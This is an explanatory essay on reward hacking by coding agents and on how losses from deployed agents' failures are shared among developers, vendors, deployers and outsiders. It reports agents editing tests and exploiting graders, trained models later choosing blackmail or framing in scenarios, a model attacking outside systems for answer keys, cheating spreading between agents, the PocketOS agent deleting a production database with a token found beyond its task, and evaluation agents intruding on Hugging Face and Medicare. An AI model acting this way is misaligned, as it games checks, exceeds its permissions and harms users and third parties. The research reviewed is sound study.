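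Another explanation is that agents turn to shortcuts when a task is going badly. In an invented example, agents make 100 attempts at hard tasks and 100 at easy ones. On the hard tasks, 80 attempts use a shortcut and 40% of those pass, compared with 20% of the honest attempts. On the easy tasks, 10 attempts use it and 90% of those pass, compared with 80% of the honest attempts. The shortcut helps on both kinds of task, yet overall only 46% of the attempts that use it pass, compared with 69% of the rest. An algorithm like the one in LEGO-RL compares attempts at the same task, so it would reinforce this shortcut despite its lower pass rate in the pooled table. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

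The Qwen Team's results from a model trained without a shortcut monitor look more like the simple story. On three versions of SWE-bench, 37.8% of its attempts used a behaviour on the team's watch list. About 76% of those attempts passed, compared with about 65% of the others. During unmonitored training, the overall pass rate could keep rising while a growing share of passes depended on shortcuts. Late in the run, the rate of passes without shortcuts fell sharply.

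Du and colleagues report how often they saw similar behaviour before they put defences in place:

- reading the repository's history: 4.6% to 20.5%
- editing test files: 2.4% to 19.4%
- downloading the reference fix: 1.9%

These figures count actions but don't measure whether the actions helped. Programmers routinely read a project's history, and they edit tests when the intended behaviour changes. In training, the history may contain the answer and the tests determine the reward, so these ordinary habits become shortcuts. The checks can also fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions. In 2.5% of the inspected tasks, the grading script itself applied the reference fix, so the reward no longer depended on what the agent had done.

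### Would a maintainer accept the code?

Held-out tests don't measure whether code is readable or fits the rest of a project. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A PR, or pull request, is a patch submitted for review.) Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

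Because reviewers are inconsistent, METR set a baseline by including 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore scores models relative to that rate, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models' scores from the automated tests were about 24 percentage points higher than their scores from the maintainers (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

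Their reasons were that some patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem at all, despite passing the tests. Newer Anthropic models failed the tests less often and more often failed only on quality. GPT-5 was noticeably weaker on quality than those models.

The comparison disadvantages the agents because they couldn't revise their patches after criticism, as a human contributor normally could. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code, and thinks better prompting might fix many of the problems. The comparison also favors the agents in one way, since the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, so the study provides little evidence about large pieces of work, and its newest model dates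 from September 2025. METR found weak signs that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference largely disappeared among the best models of their time.

Programmers often complain that agents hide errors, duplicate existing functions and add unnecessary fallbacks. METR's categories are too coarse to count these habits, but the theory predicts them. A fallback can turn a crash into a pass and rarely makes a passing run fail, and copying a function avoids the risk of breaking other code that uses the original. In a related case, the compiler that accepted invalid programs was missing error checks, and the gaps remained because no test looked for them. The complaints fit the theory, but they don't establish how often agents do these things or why.

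### Do the habits carry over to deployment?

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learn to exploit faulty tests in training can also behave worse in general. Their models learned to cheat on coding exercises, then sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals in other settings.

Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the central result in *Shallow Beliefs*, working at Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, with the openly available model Llama-3.3-70B. They took 103 coding problems, made the tests incorrect so that honest solutions would fail, and described possible shortcuts in the prompt. After 24 training steps, the models that had discovered the shortcuts were using them nearly all the time. They then tested the models in unrelated scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop the installation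 of a monitoring system and another where it could frame a colleague for a financial violation to gain a larger role. Misconduct rose as cheating became more frequent, but only in runs that learned to cheat.

Whether cheating on tests spreads to other bad behavior apparently depends on how the model interprets the cheating. When the training prompt presented the shortcuts as acceptable, the models still cheated on the tests but behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues, in another replication, found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

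The wrong tests and the hints about how to beat them make cheating almost inevitable in this set-up. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, but not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 environments from actual production training that they knew to be exploitable. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside companies' systems to get an answer key, sometimes after noting that the systems appeared to be real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The trained model still appeared well behaved when there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign that it sabotaged research, unlike the models in the 2025 study. They regard the model as a stand-in for what a developer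 might get if it made little effort to prevent reward hacking, so it probably overstates the problem in released products.

If agents behave badly mainly when there is a grader, whether that behavior carries over to deployment depends on whether they are graded there too. Many are. A user who says "make the tests pass" has supplied something very like the training verifier, while the customer whose data the agent handles provides no comparable score. Zhao and colleagues tested released products in roughly this situation and found few deliberate exploits, but many programs that worked only for what the visible tests covered. Their results can't distinguish a habit learned in training from the pressure of the task.

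### Reward or imitation?

Language models learn to program from code written by people, who also hide errors, copy functions and write code just to pass tests. A bad habit in an agent's code might come from the reward, that human code, or both. Researchers need to compare the same model trained with and without the reward to tell whether the reward caused the habit.

Some studies have examined how training affects deliberate test-beating. Qi and colleagues compared one model before and after training, and Jose and Stastny compared training on faulty tests with training on a repaired version. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models against an evaluator that submissions could trick, and also ran every submission through a stricter evaluator that blocked the known tricks. When the prompt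 described the tricks, passes on the weak evaluator rose during training while passes on the strict one stayed near zero, which is good evidence that the reward strengthened the test-beating. Zhao and colleagues also cite a benchmark by Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%.

Reward can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows, and training text can introduce that behaviour. Khalifa and Khan (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that a model learns to cheat even if only 1% of the worked examples it imitates contain cheating, and that later reinforcement learning amplifies the cheating and spreads it to other kinds of task. In preliminary work from Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues could raise or lower a model's rate of cheating by training it on documents that merely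 discussed reward hacking. Jose and Stastny likewise found that models learned to cheat faster after reading documents that described reward hacking favourably.

Agents can also pick up cheating from each other without any training. In the multi-agent study, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues gave released models ten programs written by an agent that had learned to cheat, as references for a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 85% of its own submissions and Claude Opus 5 in 17%, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. In this experiment, hardly any cheating spread when the agent that wrote the programs had only read about the tricks or only been through reinforcement learning.

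This kind of evidence is missing for the more mundane habits. METR compared finished models with people, not models before and after reinforcement learning, so the models' patches could have been rejected because of the reward, the human code the models learned from, or the lack of a chance to revise. Human code is also an imperfect standard, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their own projects had once accepted.

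Reinforcement learning on tests can also teach good habits when they help an agent pass. In one training run by Du and colleagues, the share of attempts in which the agent reread a file after changing it rose from 74% to 98%, and the number of files it examined before its first edit rose from 3.5 to 6.9. The multitask model predicts this increase when care serves the measured task. Counting hidden errors and duplicated functions at the start and end of the same run would show whether the reward encourages those too.

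## Who bears the loss when a deployed agent fails?

When a deployed agent fails, most of the loss tends to fall on whoever relied on the system it damaged. The companies behind the agent may lose reputation and customers, but their contracts make them liable for little of the financial loss. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company. Car rental businesses use PocketOS's software to manage bookings, payments, customer records and vehicles.

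### The PocketOS deletion, step by step

PocketOS founder Jer Crane described the incident about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. His company was using Cursor, an AI code editor, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch (roughly, a login that didn't fit the system it was for). It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

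For that, the agent needed an API token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane says nobody there knew it could also delete live data.

A single request then deleted the volume in nine seconds. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but a deletion sent directly to the API took effect immediately, without confirmation. The volume contained the production database that PocketOS's customers were using. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they were deleted too, and the most recent copy Crane could restore was three months old.

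The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers no longer had an account in the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

### Did PocketOS get its data back?

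Reports conflict on whether all of PocketOS's data was recovered. The technology site Techzine wrote that PocketOS could not fully recover the data from recent months. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, lists "significant data loss". But Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, says that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has "all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes a message dated 27 April in which Crane relays that Railway had recovered the data.

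The reports most likely differ because they were written at different times. When Crane wrote his long post, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered, and the gloomier reports match that stage. Abdelwahab adds that Railway keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable when they weren't. PocketOS therefore almost certainly got its data back, though the claim that all of it was recovered comes from Railway, and nobody independent seems to have checked it.

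Restoring the data didn't make up for the weekend that PocketOS and its customers had lost. An article on the legal site Mondaq puts the outage at more than 30 hours, while TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore the data within an hour of stepping in. If both are right, PocketOS and its customers spent most of the outage waiting for the right person to look at the problem.

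### What the agent's "confession" can't show

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a list of the rules it had broken and a statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. News outlets called this a confession, but The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot.

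A language model answers a question like Crane's by generating plausible text from the conversation so far, which included the deletion and an accusing question about it. The reply is not a record of the computation that led to the earlier command. The model could have written the same apology whether it had guessed badly, overlooked the rules, or registered the risk and gone ahead.

Crane says that the rules cited in the agent's reply are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and with PocketOS's own. But the quoted rule against destructive actions covers only commands for git, a program that tracks versions of code. A request to delete storage at a cloud host isn't a git command, so the agent violated the rule's obvious purpose but not its wording. On this point, the confession overstates what the agent did wrong.

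We also don't know whether training contributed. An agent trained in environments that reset after every attempt would have had little reason to treat deletion differently from other actions. What happened at PocketOS is consistent with that kind of training, but also with an ordinary mistake about which system the volume belonged to.

### What each party had decided beforehand

| Party | Earlier decision | What it lost |
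|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model developer) | To train and release a model that could take such actions | Some reputation |
| Cursor (editor vendor) | To advertise guardrails against destructive actions while relying partly on written instructions to the model | Some reputation |
| Railway (cloud host) | To let programs delete storage instantly, and to keep backups in the same volume | Staff time, some reputation |
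| PocketOS (deployer) | To leave a powerful token in a readable file, and to let the agent act without approval | More than 30 hours of service, days of repair work, customers' trust |
| Rental companies | To run their business on PocketOS's software | Access to recent bookings, a day or more of manual work |
| People hiring cars | To book a car | Time at the counter |

PocketOS bore a large part of the loss itself, so it doesn't fit the simplest version of moral hazard. In the terms of the first section, it had a high cost share s but had badly underestimated q, the chance of damage. Crane writes that he would never have stored the token if he had known what it could do.

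Crane and Railway disagree about whose fault that was. Crane says every Railway token had full powers and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens already existed, including some limited to a single project, but the process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which to choose. Even by Railway's account, the easiest way to create a token gave it far more power than the job required.

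Railway's position is closer to the standard problem. Within days of the incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, so the fix can't have taken much work. Abdelwahab explains that customers' automated scripts had always relied on requests taking effect immediately. A delay would have inconvenienced those customers, whereas the loss from an accidental deletion fell mainly on the affected customer. Railway was also trying to attract agents. Crane points out that it had promoted a new connection for AI tools the day before the deletion.

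Cursor had some warning too. Crane cites a Cursor team member who acknowledged a critical bug in December 2025, after an agent deleted files despite explicit orders to stop. The bug was in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves.

### Outsiders who never chose an agent

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unlike PocketOS, Hugging Face had not chosen to use the agents involved. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a review of such incidents by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes OpenAI as calling the break-in the most severe activity of its kind that it had identified from its models.

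OpenAI attributes the intrusion to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", and mainly to a research model that it used only internally. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that they were trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked more than to steal the answers. On either account, the harm to Hugging Face was a by-product of trying to do well in a test. The Claude model that Qi and colleagues trained on exploitable tasks did something similar, but in a simulation that involved no real company or users.

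The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had therefore been dealing with the intrusion for about a week after the attack before OpenAI recognised its own role.

The delay was much longer in Australia, where agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026 and the government learned of it only in September. Dickinson Wright lists an Australian government website containing health information alongside attempted intrusions at two US government bodies and more than 16,500 scans of the United Nations' website. In May, RubyGems, a registry of shared software packages, had to pause new sign-ups after an attack that independent researchers later linked to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI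 says it is investigating that attack and has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' activities.

Most of the cost in cases like these is staff time, which is hard for outsiders to price. Someone has to work out what the intruder reached, replace passwords and tokens, check that nothing has changed, and decide whom to warn. An organisation that hears about the intrusion three months late has to search three months of records, and in the meantime it can't protect the people whose information it holds.

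When victims learn of damage late, the agents' operator also pays a smaller share of the cost, because victims can claim only for damage they can trace. Often only the operator has the logs that would connect the damage to its agents, so it partly controls the share it pays.

### What contracts do with the loss

A business that wants compensation from its AI vendor has to start with the terms it accepted. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, disclaim warranties. Anthropic provides its services and their outputs "as is" and doesn't promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors, so an agent's mistake doesn't by itself break a promise to the customer. The customer has to decide whether an output needs human review and is responsible for all activity under its account.

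The terms then limit damages. Neither side owes the other anything for indirect losses, which under the contract include lost profits and lost data. Liability for other losses can't exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Both limits cover negligence, as far as the law allows. For trial versions of its products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* reduce the maximum to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is lower.

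Suppose the deployer in the running example has paid the developer 1 euro for each of 2,000 updates over the past year, and the agent then destroys a database worth 100,000 euros. A cap like Anthropic's would limit the developer's payment to 2,000 euros, or 2% of the damage. That looks trivial, but a developer that earns 1 euro per completed task needs to bear only 0.05% of the cost for the shortcut to stop paying. The cap alone would leave the developer with enough at stake. The exclusion of lost data does more to weaken its incentive, since it can reduce the payment to nothing. (A court might read the exclusion as applying only to indirect losses of data, in which case some claims would survive.)

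An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's costs when a third party makes a claim against it. Anthropic promises to defend its paying customers if someone alleges that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property. That promise doesn't cover a destroyed database or a website that an agent has overloaded. In return, the customer has to defend Anthropic against claims about data the customer supplied or uses that break Anthropic's usage policy. The damages cap doesn't apply to these promises, so there is no fixed limit on what the customer might owe.

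Breaching the usage policy can therefore be expensive for a deployer. According to Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the version in force since 12 November 2026 requires human oversight of high-impact decisions that affect people's rights and wellbeing. If a deployer skips that oversight and someone harmed by a decision then sues Anthropic, the deployer may have to pay for Anthropic's defence and any damages. This at least gives deployers a reason to keep a person involved. Anthropic's consumer terms make individual users responsible for all "Actions".

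Dickinson Wright also warns that a major provider's new commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The firm does not name the provider, but it is almost certainly Meta, because National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* (2026) quotes the same phrase from Meta's updated terms, which take effect on 30 October 2026. Under those terms, customers also "assume any and all risks" of Meta's AI features and of the content those features produce. A business accepts the terms by continuing to use Meta's products commercially.

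Meta's earlier terms made advertisers responsible for what its AI tools produced when they chose to use them. The new clause also covers features that Meta switches on itself, according to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), which draws on reporting by the trade magazine Adweek. Advertising agencies had complained that Meta's software was adding links, translating text and generating images in live advertisements without being asked, and at least one agency pulled running ads to remove the changes. The contract separates the decision from the loss, because Meta can turn on a feature and leave the advertiser responsible for the result.

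Meta's separate terms for business chatbots also require the business to indemnify Meta. National Law Review gives the example of a shop whose WhatsApp chatbot misstates its refund policy. The shop may face the customer's complaint and also owe Meta's defense costs.

OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Business Hub, which shows companies how their websites appear in ChatGPT, include a release, in which the business gives up certain claims in advance. Digiday's *OpenAI rewrites ChatGPT Business Hub terms after legal language raises concerns* reports that lawyers thought the first version might even cover disputes unrelated to the product. OpenAI revised the wording on 18 November 2026, hours after Digiday's first enquiry, and said it had never intended that reading. The release now covers claims arising from the business's own agent on the service. One lawyer told Digiday that customers could still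 sue for money, though this might not be practical.

All of these clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. They don't stop an outsider from making a claim or excuse a deployer from its duties to its own customers. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) reports that a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable when its website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about a refund. Whether a company in that position can recover the money from its AI supplier depends largely on the supplier's terms. PocketOS used Claude through Cursor, so a claim for its losses might have had to pass through two contracts before it reached Anthropic.

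### The case for leaving the loss with the deployer

There are good reasons to leave much of the loss with deployers. A deployer chooses which files, accounts and systems the agent can reach. Anthropic had no practical way of knowing that one of PocketOS's files contained a token with the power to delete everything, whereas PocketOS could have moved the token in minutes. The Mondaq article takes this view and treats the deletion as a failure of governance by PocketOS and Railway. Its recommended precautions are narrow permissions, human approval for irreversible actions, and backups that the same credential can't destroy, all of which long predate AI agents. (The article is wrong to call the deletion request unauthenticated, since the agent used a valid token.)

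Making the developer pay for every loss would also create a new moral hazard. In the running example, suppose a separate backup costs the deployer 1 euro per update and prevents nearly all of the 100 euros of expected harm. A deployer that bears the harm will buy the backup, but if the developer covers every loss, the deployer saves 1 euro per update by going without it.

Vendors also have something to lose, even when they owe no damages. In his post, Crane urged Railway's customers to reconsider using the service, and Railway changed its API within days. OpenAI rewrote its Business Hub terms after one reporter's questions, and paused some of its training after the summer's intrusions. But this pressure depends on publicity. Crane's post drew international coverage, which the owner of a small online shop with a corrupted database probably couldn't expect. The pressure also fell unevenly.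 By the time Railway had restored the data, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Railway seems to have kept PocketOS as a customer, and Crane wrote on 27 April that he had always loved the service.

The argument that deployers should bear the loss because they control the agent depends on how much control they actually have. It is fairly strong for PocketOS, although Railway could protect all its customers with one change instead of leaving each to discover the danger separately. It is weak for an advertiser whose ads Meta alters without being asked. In the Hugging Face case, it suggests that OpenAI should bear the loss, because OpenAI trained the agents, set their task and decided what they could reach.

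| Case | Who decided | Who paid | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | PocketOS on access and approval; Railway on instant deletion; Cursor and Anthropic on the agent's safeguards | PocketOS, the rental companies and their customers; Railway in staff time | Railway, by delaying deletions; PocketOS, by securing the token and keeping a separate backup; Cursor, by enforcing approval |
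| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI | Hugging Face; OpenAI in reputation and delayed work | OpenAI, by containing and monitoring the evaluation |
| Medicare portal access | The company running the agents | The Australian government | The company running the agents, which could also have limited the harm by giving notice sooner |
| Meta's automatic ad edits | Meta | The advertiser | Meta, by asking first; the advertiser, by checking every campaign |

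## How does the separation change what companies build and release?

A company that deploys AI agents usually sees the savings within weeks. The outages and extra maintenance can take months to appear, and another team or company may have to deal with them. Managers who get credit for the savings and never hear about these problems have reason to give agents wide access, skip confirmations, check less before release and leave the maintenance to someone else.

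A company can approve a script that loses it money even when it pays for all the damage itself. In the earlier example of an update script that skips unreadable records, the fallback earns 1 euro per task but adds 2.40 euros of expected repair work, so the company loses an average of 1.40 euros per task. If the manager who approves the script has a bonus that depends on this year's results, and only a third of the repair work falls within the year, the manager sees a gain of 1 euro against a cost of 80 cents, and approves. The fallback is profitable for anyone who bears less than 42% of the repair cost, and the manager bears only 33%.

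*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose target could have this effect. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request counts as soon as somebody merges it, even if the code fails a year later. Amazon's target was for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely, according to employees quoted in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*.

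### Access and confirmation

An agent with narrow permissions stops whenever a task requires access it doesn't have, and a person has to step in. Wide permissions prevent each of these interruptions and hurt the deployer only when something goes badly wrong.

Some jobs also require wide permissions. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a post by a reliability engineer on the blog Surfing Complexity, discusses a proposal to make agents the first responders to system failures. An agent can only do that job if it is allowed to change the live system without asking anyone. The post predicts that an agent will eventually encounter a failure it can't handle, make it worse, and leave people to sort out both the original fault and the attempted repairs. It offers no data on how likely this is.

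Confirmations have a similar cost. Suppose an engineer on 60 euros an hour takes two minutes to check each of the database agent's changes before it touches live data. The check costs 2 euros per task, and if it prevents nearly all of the 100 euros of expected harm, it is worth about fifty times that. A deployer that bears 1% of the cost of the harm still does better by skipping the check, because skipping it saves 2 euros and adds only about 1 euro to the damages the deployer expects to pay.

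An incident at Amazon in mid-December 2025 involved both choices. Its cloud business, AWS, lost one service for 13 hours. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make some changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers hadn't asked for a second person's approval, which such changes normally need.

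Amazon denies that this was an AI failure and blames misconfigured access controls. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. The service, which helps customers track their cloud spending, went down in only one region, and Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the outage.

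On either account, the engineer's permissions let the agent do more than it should have been able to, and the dispute is mostly about what to call that. Amazon afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production systems (the ones customers use), so it decided the extra step was worthwhile.

### Checks before release

The best data on how checking changes when output rises quickly come from a company studied by He and colleagues. The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer's monthly pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

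Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with developers who hadn't yet adopted AI, estimate average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median one grew from 35 lines to 61.

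Total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of pull requests tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The number that received a written comment from a person rose by about two thirds. Careful review by people at this company therefore increased somewhat, but the amount of code grew much faster.

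It is much less clear whether the code got worse. The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He et al. describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%.

These measures would show a sudden collapse in quality, and they show none, but they would miss a slow decline. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were reading the code. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, more than new features did, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI. The company may also have lost little by reviewing less. Even before the change, about half of all pull requests had received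 a human approval without any comment. Automated reviewers may catch as many faults as those approvals did, though He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate them.

### More code, and somewhat more software

Much of the extra code never reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. It matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately by the time of the study.

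With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects, and published 30% more releases. Lines of code rose to about 17 times the earlier level.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How far one can replace the other depends on the elasticity of substitution, which they estimate at 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, output is

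**Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

where X is the code coming in, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26%.

The gap between code and releases suggests that people still hold back much of what agents write. A company that wants releases to keep pace with its code therefore has a reason to remove people from the later stages. The company with the doubling target had begun to do this by the end of the study, sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

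Demirer and colleagues have only indirect evidence on quality, which neither the 180% nor the 30% measures. The evidence comes from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose from mid-2025. Total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues say this could mean that the additional apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

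### Who maintains the result

The most useful evidence on longer-run quality comes from open-source projects. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. They matched these with 1,380 similar projects that hadn't, and used a difference-in-differences design to compare how the two groups changed over time.

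In the first month after adoption, the Cursor projects added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but that gain had disappeared by the third month. The projects also had lasting increases of 30% in warnings from static analysis software, which inspects code for likely faults without running it, and 42% in a standard measure of code complexity.

Most of the increase in warnings came from the projects having more code. Once the researchers controlled for size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but projects that used it were about 9% more complex than comparable ones. Duplicated code did not increase significantly. The researchers estimated that complex code slowed later work, but complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel the gain in speed. They therefore suspect that many developers also got frustrated and stopped using the tool.

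The Cursor group is weak evidence for moral hazard because its median project had only three contributors. In a project that small, the person who adopts the tool often also maintains the code. If complexity rises anyway, people are probably underestimating how much maintenance they will have to do, since there is hardly anyone else to do it. In a large company, a manager can make the same mistake and also leave the extra work to others.

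Other studies disagree about how hard AI-written code is to maintain. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) found that code from agents changes more after it enters a project than code from people. That could mean more repairs, though code in fast-moving projects also changes a lot. In a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited in the 2× study, developers had no more difficulty extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it. Xu and colleagues, also cited there, found that the additional maintenance falls on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. If that is right, a company's average output could rise while its most experienced engineers get less of their own work done.

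Maintenance also includes keeping systems running. Great Circle, a consultancy that advises companies on managing incidents, argues that engineers learn how a system fails by doing routine work on it, such as deploying, tuning and investigating odd behaviour. When AI takes over that work, the company saves engineers' time immediately but may not notice the lost knowledge until a failure that the AI can't fix. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the same argument about industrial automation in 1983. Great Circle recommends regular practice without the tools, as airlines require of pilots. It gives no figures for how quickly engineers lose this knowledge, and it has a commercial interest in the subject.

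### Amazon's retail outages

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping website had four serious incidents in a week. During one of them, customers couldn't check out or see their account details or product prices for about six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the reporting by the Financial Times and CNBC. An internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as one factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before managers were due to discuss the document. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that the company hadn't fully established safeguards for generative AI. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

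Amazon gives a different account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved code written by AI. By its account, the engineer in that one incident followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake spread further than they should have. The company also denies introducing new approval rules for engineers who use AI.

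Amazon did tighten its rules, however. NDTV, citing documents obtained by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to get two reviews and document each change before deploying it. These requirements are consistent with Amazon's denial if they applied whether or not the engineer had used AI.

Amazon loses sales within minutes when the shopping site fails, so its cost share is high, and it introduced the friction on exactly the systems where that is true. The inequality predicts a weaker response to a fault that mainly inconveniences others. The December incident doesn't fit this prediction well. By Amazon's account, it was tiny and no customer inquired about it, yet the company made peer review mandatory.

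### Are these ordinary errors with a new tool?

Engineers sometimes deleted the wrong environment long before AI agents existed, and Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI. In October 2025, the worst AWS outage in recent times took many customers' services offline for 15 hours. It was far more serious than either of the incidents that employees linked to AI tools.

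As AI writes more code, its involvement in an incident also becomes weaker evidence that it is more error-prone than people. By April 2026, AI wrote about 90% of the pull requests at the company with the doubling target. If AI-written changes there failed as often as human ones, AI would still be involved in about nine out of ten failures. To show that agents are more error-prone, researchers would need the failure rate per change, with and without AI, for work of similar difficulty. Neither Amazon nor its critics have published those rates.

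But harm can grow even when the error rate stays the same. A company that triples the number of changes it makes, at the same failure rate, will have three times as many failures. Its dashboards may still look healthy because they often report rates, while customers have to deal with every failure.

Calling an incident "user error" also doesn't explain why the user was able to make the error. Someone gave the agent an engineer's full permissions, and someone allowed a change without a second approval. On the incentive account, companies make such decisions because the savings are immediate and any harm is remote. Inexperience would explain them just as well, since companies are still learning what agents do with the access they get.

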